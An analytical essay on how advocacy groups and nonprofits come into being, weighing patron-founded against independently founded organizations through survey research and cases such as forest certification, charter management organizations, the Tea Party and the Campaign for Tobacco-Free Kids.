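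Nownes and Neeley (1996) argued in *Toward an Explanation of Public Interest Group Formation and Proliferation* that start-up costs are so low, and possible founders so many and varied, that almost any type of group could form on almost any issue at any time. This is nearly the opposite of Walker's view that a citizen group must begin with a fairly large staff. The two views are easier to reconcile if Nownes and Neeley were describing a group's first month and Walker its first few years. Nownes and Neeley also counted an increase in patron activity among the most important reasons for the growth in the number of groups, along with low costs, the spread of affluence and education, and rapid social change.

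Part of the disagreement is over how to classify the same gift. Walker counted gifts from individuals, the most common kind of start-up aid among citizen groups, as patronage. Nownes and Neeley called individuals, "especially entrepreneurs and their friends", the driving force behind the formation of groups. The teacher's $5,000 therefore counts as evidence for the role of patrons in Walker's study and could easily count as evidence for the role of entrepreneurs in theirs.

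Both sets of findings can be true at once. Suppose that of 100 citizen groups, 11 start with no outside money, 40 start because a patron wanted them to, and 49 start because somebody had an idea and then found a friend, a church or a foundation to help pay for it. Then 89 percent had start-up aid, as Walker found, and most did not form at a patron's behest, as Nownes and Neeley found. Walker's claim about patrons' bidding fails, at least for public interest groups. But the claim covered groups of every kind, including the associations of administrators that federal agencies encouraged, and a survey of public interest groups provides no evidence about those.

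Independent founders are not representative of the public. Nownes and Neeley expected public interest groups to be most active on issues that matter to well-educated, affluent whites. Independent Sector's *Diversity in Nonprofit Entrepreneurship* (2022), a literature review from an association of American nonprofits and foundations, raises the same concern about underpaid care workers, who may have no time to organize around their own problems. It cites a 2015 study by Kim that found communities with high income inequality tended to have more nonprofits per person, but treats the result as only suggestive.

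In a later book, *Organizing for Transgender Rights*, Nownes relied on the accounts of people who had started or led American transgender rights groups. According to a review by Trans Ottawa (2020), all the founders gave the oppression of trans people as their main motive. But that oppression was old, and groups multiplied only after conferences in the 1980s and early 1990s let people meet, and again when the internet made contact easier. Many founders acknowledged that they came from privileged backgrounds, which had protected them from the worst treatment and left them able to organize. Such founders have no patron because they can do without one. The effect on which groups exist may still be similar to that of patronage, because a cause is more likely to get an organization if somebody with money or spare time cares about it.

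### The reply, and the weaknesses of both surveys

The political scientists Douglas Imig and Jeffrey Berry replied in the same volume of the journal with *Patrons and Entrepreneurs* (1996), which draws on research into social movements, some of it Imig's own. Nownes then answered their reply. Berry had worked on the question since the 1970s, when he tested Truman's account against Salisbury's and largely sided with the entrepreneurs, so he was not inclined to favor patrons.

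Imig's earlier work, which the reply cites, best shows how he differs from Nownes and Neeley. In *Political Opportunity and the Rise and Decline of Interest Group Sectors*, Meyer and Imig (1993) argued that scholars should stop studying one group at a time and study sectors, meaning all the groups that pursue similar aims. Groups within a sector tend to form in waves, which Meyer and Imig explained by treating free riding as a tendency that weakens or strengthens with events. For example, contributions to Common Cause rose after the Watergate scandal, and environmental groups gained members when the Reagan administration provoked environmentalists.

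If that is right, a survey of founders can show who acted but not why so many people acted in the same few years. A founder in 1971 may sincerely report that nobody asked her to start an environmental group. But foundations had become interested in the environment for the same reasons she had, and perhaps she knew it. Meyer and Imig thought group leaders were unusually sensitive to the market for support, because they have to be. Leaders define their concerns with members and sponsors in mind, and nearly all public interest groups appeal to the same educated middle class and the same fairly small set of foundations and government funders. A founder may have five ideas of her own and pursue the one for which she thinks she can get a grant.

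This objection doesn't restore Walker's strong claim, because anticipating what a patron would like is different from following a patron's orders. But it does mean that "independent" covers both people who would have gone ahead regardless and people who would not have.

Sixty founders is also a small sample, and "most" could mean as few as 31. If the 60 were a random draw from a large population, about 39 (65 percent) would have to report independent origins before one could be reasonably sure that the true figure was above half. Walker's 115 citizen groups give a more precise estimate, but of a less clearly defined quantity. *Assessing the Importance of Financial and Human Capital* (2011) reads Nownes and Neeley as offering Walker qualified support, which seems fair given how much of the disagreement depends on the words "many" and "most". The paper also compared American media markets and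 found that a community's supply of people with time and skills mattered more to the strength of its interest groups than its money. That favors the entrepreneurs, although the study counted tax-exempt organizations of many kinds, few of which resemble a national advocacy group.

Survivorship bias affects both Walker's survey and Nownes and Neeley's. If patrons keep their groups alive, the surviving groups will make founding by patrons look more common than it was, and Nownes and Neeley's conclusion is even safer than it looks.

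The bias could also run the other way, if patrons often tire of the groups they found. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Billionaires Can Build by Supporting Dedicated Changemakers* argues that entrepreneurs used to top-down decisions and quick returns are bound to lose interest in civic institutions when change is slow. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but if it is right, many patron-founded groups will be missing from the surveys.

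Self-report causes different problems in each survey. Founders like to take credit for starting an organization, so they may understate what a funder contributed. A survey of founders may also miss the groups that matter most here. If a program officer conceived the group and hired a director, it isn't obvious who the founder is, and the director who fills in the form may by then think of the group as her own creation. Walker's respondents had less reason to take credit but often knew less. Nearly half of his groups had begun by 1945, so the person who answered in 1980 was usually relying on what others had said.

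One way to avoid survivorship bias is to question people before they start. Andersson, in work described by Indiana University's O'Neill School, collected data from 103 people at workshops on planning a new nonprofit. They expected to have about three sources of money each, most often philanthropic grants (67 percent) and donations (57 percent). They were planning nonprofits of all kinds and describing their hopes. Still, most were independent founders who had a patron in mind before they had an organization.

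### Karnofsky's list

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, and later helped to run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. In a 2015 essay on GiveWell's blog, he wrote that he was surprised by how often funders had taken a leading role in creating what were now major nonprofits. One would expect organizations to be started by people who can work on them full-time, as most successful companies seem to be.

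His examples included the Sandler Foundation, which helped found the investigative newsroom ProPublica, the Center for American Progress, the Center for Responsible Lending and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. Another was the philanthropist Ed Scott, who was responsible for starting the Center for Global Development, a think tank. Scott also co-founded DATA, a campaign on debt, AIDS and trade in Africa, with Bill Gates and George Soros, and founded Friends of the Global Fight, which builds American support for the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. The Gates Foundation had been integral to creating several of the organizations it supported most heavily, such as the vaccine alliance GAVI.

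Karnofsky also skimmed the Wikipedia pages of ten major American think tanks. A funder seemed to have played a major part at the beginning of five of the think tanks (Brookings, Cato, Demos, Heritage and Roosevelt). He did not count the other five (the American Enterprise Institute, Manhattan, Hudson, Urban and the Economic Policy Institute).

Karnofsky's five out of ten would be a weak estimate even if he had picked the ten think tanks at random, since the true share could be anywhere from about 20 to 80 percent. His definition matters more than the sampling. He counted a think tank if it had started as a foundation, if a foundation had conceived it, or if a philanthropist was one of its co-founders. Heritage meets this definition, but in the usual account two congressional aides, Paul Weyrich and Edwin Feulner, wanted a conservative think tank, and the brewer Joseph Coors gave these independent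 founders seed money. The Urban Institute does not meet it, though President Johnson's administration pushed for its creation and Walker would have called the government its patron. Depending on how strictly a reader defines founding, the count could range from three to seven out of ten.

He offered four reasons, all of them tentative, why funders might start nonprofits more often than investors start companies:

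- Investors all want returns, whereas philanthropists want very different things. Someone with an idea for a nonprofit may not bother to write it up until a particular funder shows interest, and will then tailor it to that funder.
- A company can sometimes grow on its own sales until investors have to take it seriously. A young nonprofit usually has no such option and depends on what a few big donors prefer.
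- Founding a company is a gamble with a possible fortune at the end. Founding a nonprofit without secure funding carries the risk but not the fortune. This matters especially for organizations that need somebody senior to lead them.
- A person who sees a good business idea badly carried out may start a competitor. Someone who sees the same in a well-funded nonprofit may go to work there instead. Funders therefore have a better chance of finding good leaders for organizations they have already set up.

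A reader of the essay put the first reason more neatly, saying that a philanthropist is both an investor and a paying customer, and that where there are few customers, new projects tend to start in response to what one of them wants. Charities with many small donors should therefore more often be started by independent founders. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it fits the difference between Karnofsky's cases and those of Nownes and Neeley. Karnofsky's are mostly think tanks, newsrooms and grant-making bodies with professional staffs and no members. Walker left such organizations out of his survey.

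Another reader pointed out that rich people start companies too, citing Peter Thiel's role in Palantir and Elon Musk's in SolarCity. Karnofsky accepted the examples but still thought the pattern was much more common among nonprofits. He doubted that more small early grants would change this, saying that an untested founder can often raise a little money from personal connections but still has to find a funder with the same goals. In most of the cases he cited, the first funder had put in a large sum at once.

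The most damaging comment came from a former employee of the J.M. Kaplan Fund, a foundation that preferred to coax existing organizations into neglected areas. He told Karnofsky that the list of disappointments was at least as long as the list of successes. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably true. He had meant only that funder-initiated organizations make up a significant portion of major nonprofits, not that they usually succeed.

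Both can be right. Suppose funders start 50 nonprofits and other people start 950, and five from each group become major. Then funders started half of all major nonprofits, even though 45 of their 50 attempts did not become major. A funder's nonprofit in this example is 19 times as likely to become major as anyone else's, but that could be entirely because it began with millions of dollars. Karnofsky advised funders to treat creating an organization as a viable possibility but "something of a last resort", since it takes much more work than supporting an existing one.

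### Six cases

| Case | Idea and first leader | Constituency beforehand | Who could close it | Sponsorship public? | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mothers Against Drunk Driving | Candy Lightner | Bereaved families, unorganized | Its own board | Yes | Independent founder |
| Environmental Defense Fund | Scientists and a lawyer | Local conservationists | Its own board | Yes | Independent founders, early foundation money |
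| National Student Association | Students | Students on many campuses | Its members | No | Later maintenance funding, concealed |
| Center for Global Development | Ed Scott and his co-founders | Researchers, but no membership | Its board, or its main donor by leaving | Yes | Funder-conceived |
| Citizens for Fire Safety | Chemical manufacturers | None that the group answered to | The manufacturers | No | Front group |
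| Tea Party | Disputed | Conservative voters | Nobody, for the local groups | In part | Mixed |

A Saylor Academy textbook chapter on interest groups cites Mothers Against Drunk Driving as an example of a group started by one person. Lightner founded it in 1980, after a drunk driver killed her daughter. Nownes and Neeley describe this kind of founding, in which a specific event moves one determined person to act. Government and foundation grants came later, but they might well have counted as start-up aid on a loosely worded questionnaire.

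The Environmental Defense Fund began in 1967, when a small group on Long Island went to court to stop the spraying of DDT. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Birkenstocks in Gucci Gulch* gives much of the credit for the public interest lobby to Ralph Nader, who popularized the idea of young lawyers forcing change, and to McGeorge Bundy's Ford Foundation, which put millions of dollars into public interest law firms. It lists the Environmental Defense Fund among the new organizations of the time. Ford's money helped make public interest litigation a profession, but the Environmental Defense Fund's founders had already gone to court.

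The Center for Global Development can be called funder-conceived because Scott played a large part in founding it, though he had co-founders, including the economist who became its first president. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which grew out of a foundation's plans in the 1990s, falls at about the same point on the scale.

Citizens for Fire Safety campaigned against limits on flame-retardant chemicals in furniture. It described itself as a coalition of fire professionals, doctors, community activists and industry leaders. In 2012 *Chicago Tribune* reporters found from its tax and lobbying records that it had three members, Albemarle, Chemtura and ICL Industrial Products, all makers of flame retardants. Its income from 2008 to 2010, about $17 million, came entirely from members' dues and assessments, apart from interest. In its tax filings, the group said its purpose was to promote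 its members' common business interests. The companies had concealed their role from the legislators and the public the group addressed, so it meets both tests for a front group, control and concealment.

### The Tea Party

The Tea Party, a wave of conservative protests and local groups that began in 2009, is harder to classify. Critics called it "astroturf", or fake grassroots, while supporters described it as a spontaneous revolt against taxes and government spending. *Interest Groups as Political Participation*, an OpenStax textbook chapter, reports that many ordinary citizens supported the movement because it opposed tax increases, and that wealthy sponsors supported it too. One of its backers, FreedomWorks, is an offshoot of Citizens for a Sound Economy, which the industrialists Charles and David Koch founded in 1984. Lumen Learning's version of the text adds that many people trace the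 movement's origins to Citizens for a Sound Economy and to Americans for Prosperity, another Koch-backed group.

Much of the dispute goes away if one classifies each group separately. Citizens for a Sound Economy was a funder-conceived group. FreedomWorks inherited its staff and purpose, so it is indirectly patron-founded. Volunteers, however, ran the local Tea Parties. Theda Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson, who attended meetings and interviewed members for a 2012 book, counted roughly a thousand of these local groups. The national organizations offered them training, speakers and publicity, which is closer to maintenance funding than to founding.

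Control is the better test of whether the local groups were fronts, and by that test they were not. Skocpol and Williamson found that most of the members they met wanted to keep Social Security and Medicare, which they thought they had earned, while the free-market organizations in Washington wanted to cut or privatize them. A sponsor that controlled its front group would not have tolerated that disagreement. The sponsors could have closed FreedomWorks, but the people in the local groups could have kept meeting.

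The sponsors influenced the movement as a whole through the professional organizations, which often spoke for the Tea Party on national television and in Congress, while local volunteers rarely did. The local anger was real, but the record doesn't settle whether it would have grown into a national movement without those organizations or produced only scattered meetings.

### How much of the finding holds

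Few citizen groups last without outside money near the beginning, and a substantial minority exist because a patron wanted them to. Walker's stronger claim, that patrons created most groups of the period, does not hold for citizen groups. Nownes and Neeley, whose survey is the main evidence against that claim, explicitly acknowledge this minority. Funders probably conceive a larger share of organizations with professional staffs and no members, possibly about half of the prominent ones, though that figure is based on Karnofsky's ten Wikipedia pages and similar lists of successes.

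Funders exercise more power by deciding which groups grow than by thinking up new ones. Ideas for groups are common and, according to Nownes and Neeley, starting a group costs little, but money for a staff of twenty is scarce. A funder who chooses among forty independent founders can therefore shape a field about as thoroughly as one who invents a group.

The most important number is still unknown: the share of all attempts to found a group, including failed ones, that began with a funder. Shepherd and Patzelt (2025), in *What About Me?*, complain that research on entrepreneurship has mostly excluded, ignored or "danced around" the creation of nonprofits. To measure that share, a researcher would have to repeat what Andersson did at his workshops, but with would-be advocacy groups and the program officers who approach them, and then follow everyone for ten years.

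## How a funder shapes a group when there is no earlier movement to redirect

The channeling thesis grew out of movements that were already under way when the money arrived. Written out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. A movement has tactics that its own people prefer.
2. Funders prefer milder tactics.
3. Funding changes which tactics prevail.
4. Therefore the movement ends up milder than it would have been without the funding.

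Protest in the civil rights movement came before most of the foundation money, so there is good evidence of what the movement itself preferred. It is also fairly easy to show that most funders prefer milder tactics, though some foundations knowingly funded militant civil rights groups. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the Ford Foundation of the 1960s favored education and research over direct action, and later put millions of dollars into litigation. The preference outlasted the 1960s. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Warping Effects of Philanthropy* recounts how Darren Walker, then Ford's president, fell out with prison abolitionists by backing a plan to replace New York's Rikers Island jail with several smaller ones.

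Funding can change which tactics prevail in a group, through selection or pressure. Concluding that it changes the movement's tactics overall requires an assumption people seldom state, that nothing elsewhere in the movement makes up for the change. If a group gives up marching to please a foundation, the members who wanted to march may leave and start another group, and there may be as many marches in the city as before. A careful study of one group can't rule this out.

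The transport policy organization had no members, habits or preferred tactics before a foundation planned, staffed and paid for it, so the foundation had no earlier tactics to divert it from. We also cannot say that the foundation made it more militant or more moderate than it would otherwise have been, because without the foundation it would not exist.

The foundation may still have had more influence over tactics than it would have had over an existing group, since nobody else was there to argue. Comparing the organization before and after the funding cannot reveal that influence, because the organization did not exist before the foundation funded it. A researcher can instead ask whether campaigning on transport would have been more disruptive without the foundation, though the answer is hard to find.

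### Founding conditions

Suppose the foundation sets up the organization as a 501(c)(3) charity with the mission of improving the evidence on transport policy. It hires an economist from the transport department as director, at a salary high enough to tempt her away. She and the foundation appoint retired officials to the board, hire analysts as staff, and agree to judge the work by how often legislative committees cite it.

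Five years later the state announces a highway through a poor neighborhood, and a junior analyst suggests helping the residents block the bulldozers. Nobody on the staff has ever organized a protest, and the group has no members to call. The director has known the officials on the other side for decades. A blockade would not raise the citation count and might lower it. The staff drops the idea in a meeting, and the foundation never hears about it.

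The organization's tactics came from decisions that the foundation had made, or helped to make, before the analyst was hired. The foundation did not pressure anyone or choose among competing groups. Some of those decisions constrain the group more than others. Charity law leaves a good deal of room for lawful protest, but salaries probably matter more than they seem to. Employing twenty people at an average cost of $120,000 takes $2.4 million a year. Raising that from $50 dues would require 48,000 members, so in practice the organization needs a few large grants every year and has to remain the kind of organization that gets them.

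Early choices also persist through hiring. The first director hires the second layer of staff, who hire the third, and people who enjoy writing policy papers apply to groups that publish them. Sociologists who study companies call this imprinting and have tried to measure it.

Arthur Stinchcombe started this line of research in 1965 by using census figures to compare the workforces of American industries that formed in different periods. Industries that dated from before the factory still relied more on family labor than newer ones did, and he inferred that organizations tend to keep the features that were usual when their kind began. The comparison is suggestive at best, since farms may rely on family labor because it still suits farming.

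In the 1990s James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton ran a Stanford study of young technology companies in Silicon Valley. They asked founders how they had first imagined the company would choose its employees, keep them and control their work. Some founders had imagined a bureaucracy with job descriptions and written procedures, and others something closer to a family. Companies that started with the bureaucratic model later had more managers and administrators for their size. Companies that switched models lost more of their staff, which helps to explain why the first model tends to survive.

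These researchers measured staffing and turnover in businesses, so their results are only indirect evidence about an advocacy group's tactics. The results also do not show that founding conditions are permanent. Students for a Democratic Society became revolutionary within a decade because its members could vote to change its direction. A group without members cannot change this way, so founding conditions should last longest in professional organizations, the kind funders most often create.

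### Forest certification

Tim Bartley's 2007 article *How Foundations Shape Social Movements* examines foundations that helped build a field, a set of organizations that deal with one another and share a view of their purpose. His case is forest certification. An inspector checks a forest against a published standard, and if it passes, the owner can sell its timber under a label. The best-known label belongs to the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which sets the standard and accredits the inspectors. Bartley assembled a data set of foundation grants, conducted in-depth interviews and drew on archives to trace how foundation money could lead activists from timber boycotts to certification.

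The idea itself came from elsewhere. *Some notes on the early years of FSC* (Synnott, 2005) traces it to Friends of the Earth in Britain, a small timber trading company and an alliance of North American woodworkers. Synnott became the FSC's first executive director and took part in much of what he describes. In 1987 Friends of the Earth published a guide that sorted timber dealers by their use of tropical wood and listed Harrods and the hardware chain B&Q among those destroying the rainforest. Two years later Britain submitted the group's proposal for a study of timber labeling to the International Tropical Timber Organization, the intergovernmental body for the trade. Malaysia strongly opposed it, with support from Indonesia and Cameroon, and the British delegation removed every mention of certification from the objectives. In 1990 Hubert Kwisthout, who ran the trading company, proposed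 an independent monitoring agency instead. The woodworkers took up his idea at their founding conference that November.

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) had independent founders, but foundations were involved early. In the summer of 1990 the Homeland Foundation commissioned interviews on what a credible system would require, and the interviewer, Robert Simeone, later suggested the organization's name. The MacArthur Foundation's *Forest Stewardship Council* page lists grants totaling at least $900,000 by 1999, starting with $100,000 in 1992 to establish the organization. MacArthur and the British branch of the World Wildlife Fund (WWF) also provided the initial money for consultations in eleven countries to prepare for the founding assembly of October 1993.

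In the United States the foundations did much more. Candid's *Managing a Funder Collaborative*, a case study written for other grant-makers, describes how Fran Korten of the Ford Foundation came home in 1993, after supporting community forestry from Ford's offices in Manila and Jakarta, and found that American efforts lagged. When the certifier SmartWood asked her to pay for a first meeting of interested organizations, she agreed at once and brought along a grant-maker from the Pew Charitable Trusts. The Pew grant-maker asked the group whether it wanted a small market of committed buyers or a change in how the mainstream industry cut timber. The group chose to change the industry, and Korten concluded that Ford could not pay for that alone.

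She found partners at the Rockefeller Brothers Fund and MacArthur, among others. Eventually 35 to 40 organizations met twice a year, including grant-makers, nonprofits, consultants and companies that sold certified wood. At the end of each three-day meeting, the funders met privately to go through ten to twenty problems and discuss who could pay for what. They raised the money to create the FSC's American chapter and the Certified Forest Products Council, a version of a British group of companies that had agreed to buy certified wood, and helped find leaders for both. Grants listed on the MacArthur Foundation's *Certified Forest Products Council* page include $180,000 in 1997 to link well-run forests with buyers, $555,000 in 1999 for general operations, and $31,000 to coordinate celebrity announcements promoting the FSC.

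Michael Northrop of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund counted "ten, maybe fifteen institutions" that foundations had "catalyzed or provided funding to". The phrase covers both creating an institution and only funding one, and funders describing a success have some reason to blur the difference. Still, the two American organizations seem to be clear cases of groups founded by their funders.

Bartley was mainly interested in how this affected environmentalists who were already campaigning. Conservation groups had promoted boycotts of tropical timber since the late 1980s. Synnott believed that everyone at the FSC's first planning meeting, in San Francisco in 1991, wanted a positive alternative to bans, though this never appeared in the minutes. WWF opposed a general boycott as a matter of policy. The Rainforest Action Network and Greenpeace remained interested in selective boycotts but still joined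 the discussions.

Boycotters and certifiers needed each other. A retailer under attack for selling rainforest timber needs to know what it can sell instead, and a label identifies acceptable wood. But retailers have little reason to use the label unless they fear a campaign against them. When the Rainforest Action Network's campaign against Home Depot ended in 1999, the company promised to give preference to certified wood. In Mongabay's *Timber certification is not enough to save rainforests* (2010), the network's Lafcadio Cortesi explained that the network encouraged customers and investors to look to the FSC because it ran market campaigns, which depend on buying power. The campaigners had kept their tactics, but their demands now came from the certification field.

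Foundations also paid to win over people who might have objected. According to Rockefeller Brothers Fund's *Sustainable Forestry*, the fund supported the Western Ancient Forest Campaign and the Wilderness Society's media work to "educate" grassroots forest advocates "who might otherwise have been hostile". The World Rainforest Movement had already objected in March 1992. Having heard that the FSC would favor small community forestry and shut out industrial logging, it complained to other organizations that it seemed "bizarre in the extreme" to invite industrial loggers. WWF's British branch replied that medium and large producers should qualify if an independent inspector approved them. The American groups' later decision to pursue the mainstream market was in line with WWF's position.

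Bartley concluded that the new field had "embedded social movement actors in new networks, logics, and standards of success". This differs from selection and pressure, which both act through the choice of whom to fund or on what terms. A hypothetical forest group that takes no foundation money has no grant to lose, and funders can only pass it over. But it still has to respond to the field, even though it never joined. When it confronts a retailer, the retailer offers to buy certified wood. Reporters ask whether the group supports the label, and its ambitious young staff see jobs at the certifiers. Funders in this field counted acres certified, and a successful boycott adds no acres by itself.

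It is less certain how much of this the foundations caused. Bartley (2003), in *Certifying Forests and Factories*, compared forest products with clothing, where factory certification emerged at around the same time, and found that activist campaigns against companies and a political climate that favored markets over new regulation contributed to both. Foundations may have determined how fast forest certification grew in America, and who ran it, without being the reason it existed. Soskis's (2013) review of the literature on philanthropy, *GiveWell Annotated Bibliography*, praised Bartley's research but noted that it doesn't fully address whether certification achieved more or less than boycotts. Bartley's account therefore doesn't establish whether forests gained or lost when the campaigns moved into certification.

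In the case Bartley studied, activists were already running boycotts and had put objections on record before the funders came, so he could identify what changed. His study shows that funders can build the setting in which activists work. For an issue where funders may have built that setting before there were any activists, his findings can guide what to look for, but they are only indirect evidence that this happened.

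### Charter schools in California

The most detailed evidence of how funders shape new organizations comes from education. Charter schools are publicly funded, privately managed schools that parents choose. In the early 1990s, their supporters mostly imagined single schools under local control. Within about a decade, foundations had instead put charter management organizations at the center of the field. These are nonprofits that run several schools from a central office and plan to open more.

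In *Philanthropic Foundations as Institutional Entrepreneurs in the California Charter School Field*, Quinn, Tompkins-Stange and Meyerson (2012) use "institutional entrepreneur" to mean someone who changes the accepted way of organizing an activity. They compiled data on 556 grants to California charter organizations between 1999 and 2005, worth about $187 million. They also interviewed 41 people and attended nine foundation-sponsored events, and one of them sat in on some of a foundation's staff meetings for fifteen months.

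Kim Smith, who ran the NewSchools Venture Fund, wanted charter schools to reach the scale of for-profit school management companies without attracting the same hostility. She combined the companies' management methods with the nonprofit status of individual charter schools and called the result a charter management organization. She helped write the business plan for the first one, Aspire Public Schools, which received $500,000 from her fund in 2000 and several million more soon after from the Gates, Broad and Walton foundations. All the growth in foundation giving to California charter schools from 1999 to 2005 went to organizations of this type. By 2005 there were fourteen of them, with over 18,000 students, about 9 percent of the state's charter enrollment.

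Grant contracts specified test results, the makeup of the executive team and deadlines for opening new schools. Funders hired consultants to write the grantees' business plans and sometimes took seats on their boards. The organizations advertised jobs such as "Vice President of Strategic Growth" and recruited from management consulting. Almost everyone interviewed said that meeting the growth targets had become a focus of their work, and some thought this focus was hurting the teaching.

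Founding conditions, pressure and selection all appear in this case. Aspire planned to grow from the beginning. Other leaders had meant to run one school or a few but changed their minds when the money ran out. One recalled a funder's offer: "if you create ten schools, I'll give you money". The founder of a successful single school, the kind people called a "mom and pop" charter in conversation, could not get into a conference in her own neighborhood because the organizers thought she had too little impact.

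The researchers considered the alternative explanation that the new organizations simply ran better schools. They could not fully rule this out, but the growth came before there was evidence either way, and a later evaluation that foundations commissioned found that results varied widely. They also acknowledged that educators had promoted the design alongside the funders, and that its standards became self-enforcing as leaders came to treat growth as a mark of belonging. A visitor in 2008 would have met many people who sincerely believed in growth, but could not have told from their answers who had believed in it before the grants.

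### What to compare a patron-founded group with

A patron-founded group has no past to compare it with, so researchers need another comparison. They have at least three options, each with its own weakness.

The easiest comparison is with groups on the same issue that started in other ways. The Tyee (2009) describes the rivalry between two forest certification programs, the FSC, which it credits to environmental activists, and the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which the forest industry created. Any systematic difference between their standards is some evidence of how founders shape an organization. Adding each group's origin to an inventory of environmental groups like the one Jenkins and colleagues used would allow the same comparison across a whole movement.

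A comparison of member-founded and patron-founded groups would still be easy to misread. Suppose six of ten member-founded groups hold protests and only one of ten patron-founded groups does. The figures would be the same whether patrons had made their groups less confrontational or had founded them to supply the economists they thought a movement of protesters lacked.

Groups that applied for money and didn't get it come closer to showing what would have happened without it. If a foundation scores forty proposals and funds ten, the eleventh and twelfth probably resemble the ninth and tenth. Two groups on each side are too few to compare, so a researcher would need to follow groups from many rounds of grants for several years to see what the money changed. Foundations seldom publish the names of those they turn down. For a group that a funder conceived itself, the nearest equivalent is a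 losing applicant in an open call, or a plan that the foundation wrote and then dropped. Some of the losing applicants will disappear, and leaving them out of the comparison would repeat the survivorship problem in Walker's survey.

Public opinion is a third possible point of comparison. If 70 percent of people want a highway canceled and the only transport organization asks for a better environmental review, its funder may have set its goals lower than a group formed by the public would have. Polls are a better guide to goals than to tactics, because many people who want the highway canceled would also dislike a blockade. On a new or technical issue, most people have no settled opinion, and the organization itself may be shaping what they think.

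Few researchers have tried any of this on patron-founded groups. Most studies are about who receives grants. *Elitism, Pluralism, or Resource Dependency*, a study of environmental giving by California foundations, found that no single theory explained the pattern and left the effect on the groups to future research.

### Adding to a movement or taking from it

A defender of patrons can accept everything so far and still deny that any harm results. On this view, the transport organization took nothing from anyone. People who wanted to block bulldozers before it existed can still do so, and officials now also hear from twenty analysts who share some of the protesters' concerns.

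Much of the disagreement is about whether a "milder" movement is one where protest makes up a smaller share of the work or one where there is less protest in total. Suppose ten full-time organizers work on an issue, all of them on protest, and a foundation creates an organization with thirty policy staff who are new to the cause. Protest falls from 100 percent of the paid work to 25 percent, but ten people are still organizing it, so the movement is milder on average and still as disruptive as before. If four of the ten organizers then take better-paid jobs at the new organization and nobody replaces them, the foundation has reduced the amount of protest without asking anyone to stop.

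Whether a newly funded group's hiring weakens other groups depends on the supply of people. *Reinvigorating The Study of Organizational Processes in Social Movements (2006)* proposes treating activists as part of a labor market, which seems right. Where only a few dozen people know the subject, nearly every senior hire is a loss to another group, at least for some years. Where skills are common, or where the new salaries keep people who would otherwise have quit the cause, the group can hire freely without harming others. Over time it may also train people whom other groups later recruit.

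Attention is scarcer than staff in some places but not others. A legislative hearing might have room for four witnesses. If the foundation's economist takes a seat that would have gone to a neighborhood leader, the neighborhood loses a witness, but if the seat would have gone to the highway builders, the neighborhood gains an ally. A new group can also increase the number of hearings.

Legitimacy is the hardest of these to measure, and a group can lose it without losing funding. Foundation money for single charter schools stayed level, but funders and the new organizations began to treat the schools as amateurs, and the schools' leaders could not get into meetings where people were deciding the future of the field. Something similar could happen to protesters if officials start asking why they can't be as reasonable as the people at the institute. Conversely, militants may make moderates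 more attractive to donors. Herbert Haines found in the 1980s that outside funding for moderate civil rights groups had risen as other groups became more radical.

Much of this can be checked in records. To find out whether the transport organization took staff or influence from its movement, a researcher can look up where its first twenty employees worked before, whether anyone filled the jobs they left, and who testified at hearings in the years before and after its founding.

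## A test case: the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids

The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an American anti-smoking organization, is one of the few patron-founded groups whose records are good enough for checks of this kind. Reporters covered its founding, its main funder paid for evaluations, and its chief negotiator later described his career in court testimony. In 1997 it joined secret talks with the cigarette companies, and many of its allies accused its leaders of selling out.

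### A foundation builds an organization

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, the largest health philanthropy in the United States at the time, did little about smoking until Steven Schroeder became its president around 1990. According to *Charities Try to Snuff Out Smoking* (Marchetti, 1996), some board members feared controversy and others worried that the foundation had no experience with tobacco. Schroeder won them over by pointing out that more than 400,000 Americans died each year of diseases related to smoking and that 3,000 children took up smoking each day. The foundation began funding policy research in 1992 and then funded state anti-smoking coalitions through a program called SmokeLess States.

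The idea of a national organization is hard to credit to one person, but it seems to have come from the foundation. Joe Marx, its spokesman, recalled in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tobacco Road Block* (2005) that it had "felt compelled to create its own organization". He thought the movement had no well-financed center for communications, advocacy and policy research, while the industry spent billions on promotion. He had a point, since the national cancer, heart and lung charities had shared a small coalition for federal work, the Coalition on Smoking or Health, since 1982. Its staff director until 1991 was the lawyer Matthew Myers, who testified in *United States' Written Direct Examination of Matthew L. Myers* (2005) that he did the job while also a partner in a private firm.

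A shortage of money is a weak reason for starting a new group, though, because funders could give grants to existing groups instead, and several of those groups wanted them. Action on Smoking and Health, a Washington group led by the lawyer John Banzhaf, had helped get cigarette advertising off television and smoking off domestic flights, mostly through legal complaints and lobbying. Its budget was $1.2 million a year, mainly from small individual gifts. Banzhaf told Marchetti that foundations preferred cautious work such as education and research, and that with more lawyers his group would already have won limits on smoking in public places.

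Doctors Ought to Care, based in Houston, ridiculed the tobacco industry, calling Marlboro "Barfboro," and protested at sporting events the industry sponsored. Its annual budget ranged from about $45,000 to $150,000, depending on whether any foundation had helped that year. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation turned it down twice. In 1992 a program officer explained that the broadcast advertising the group proposed would be enormously expensive and would not be a strategic use of grant funds. The foundation did want advertising, but from a different kind of group. Four years later, the organization it had created opened with a newspaper advertising campaign directed at members of Congress.

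William Novelli, a marketing executive, led the new group. He had sold detergent, worked on Richard Nixon's 1972 re-election campaign, co-founded the public relations agency Porter/Novelli and helped to run the relief organization CARE. He described himself to Lonkevich, in *Taking On the Tobacco Giants*, as a pragmatist who thought that ideology often gets in the way of solving problems. It is unclear who picked him. In 1995 he began working with the foundation, the American Medical Association and the American Cancer Society on a coalition to help the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assert its authority over tobacco, and the new organization grew out of that coalition. He was in place before the organization had a board, which suggests that the funders and their partners chose him.

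The foundation and the cancer society announced the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids in February 1996. It soon became known as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the name of the earlier coalition. According to its launch notice, reproduced in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids* (1997), it would be a "free-standing institution" with its own board and staff. The focus on children was shrewd. Bridgespan's *The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids* (2025), a case study by a consulting firm for nonprofits, describes youth smoking as a politically palatable way into the wider issue.

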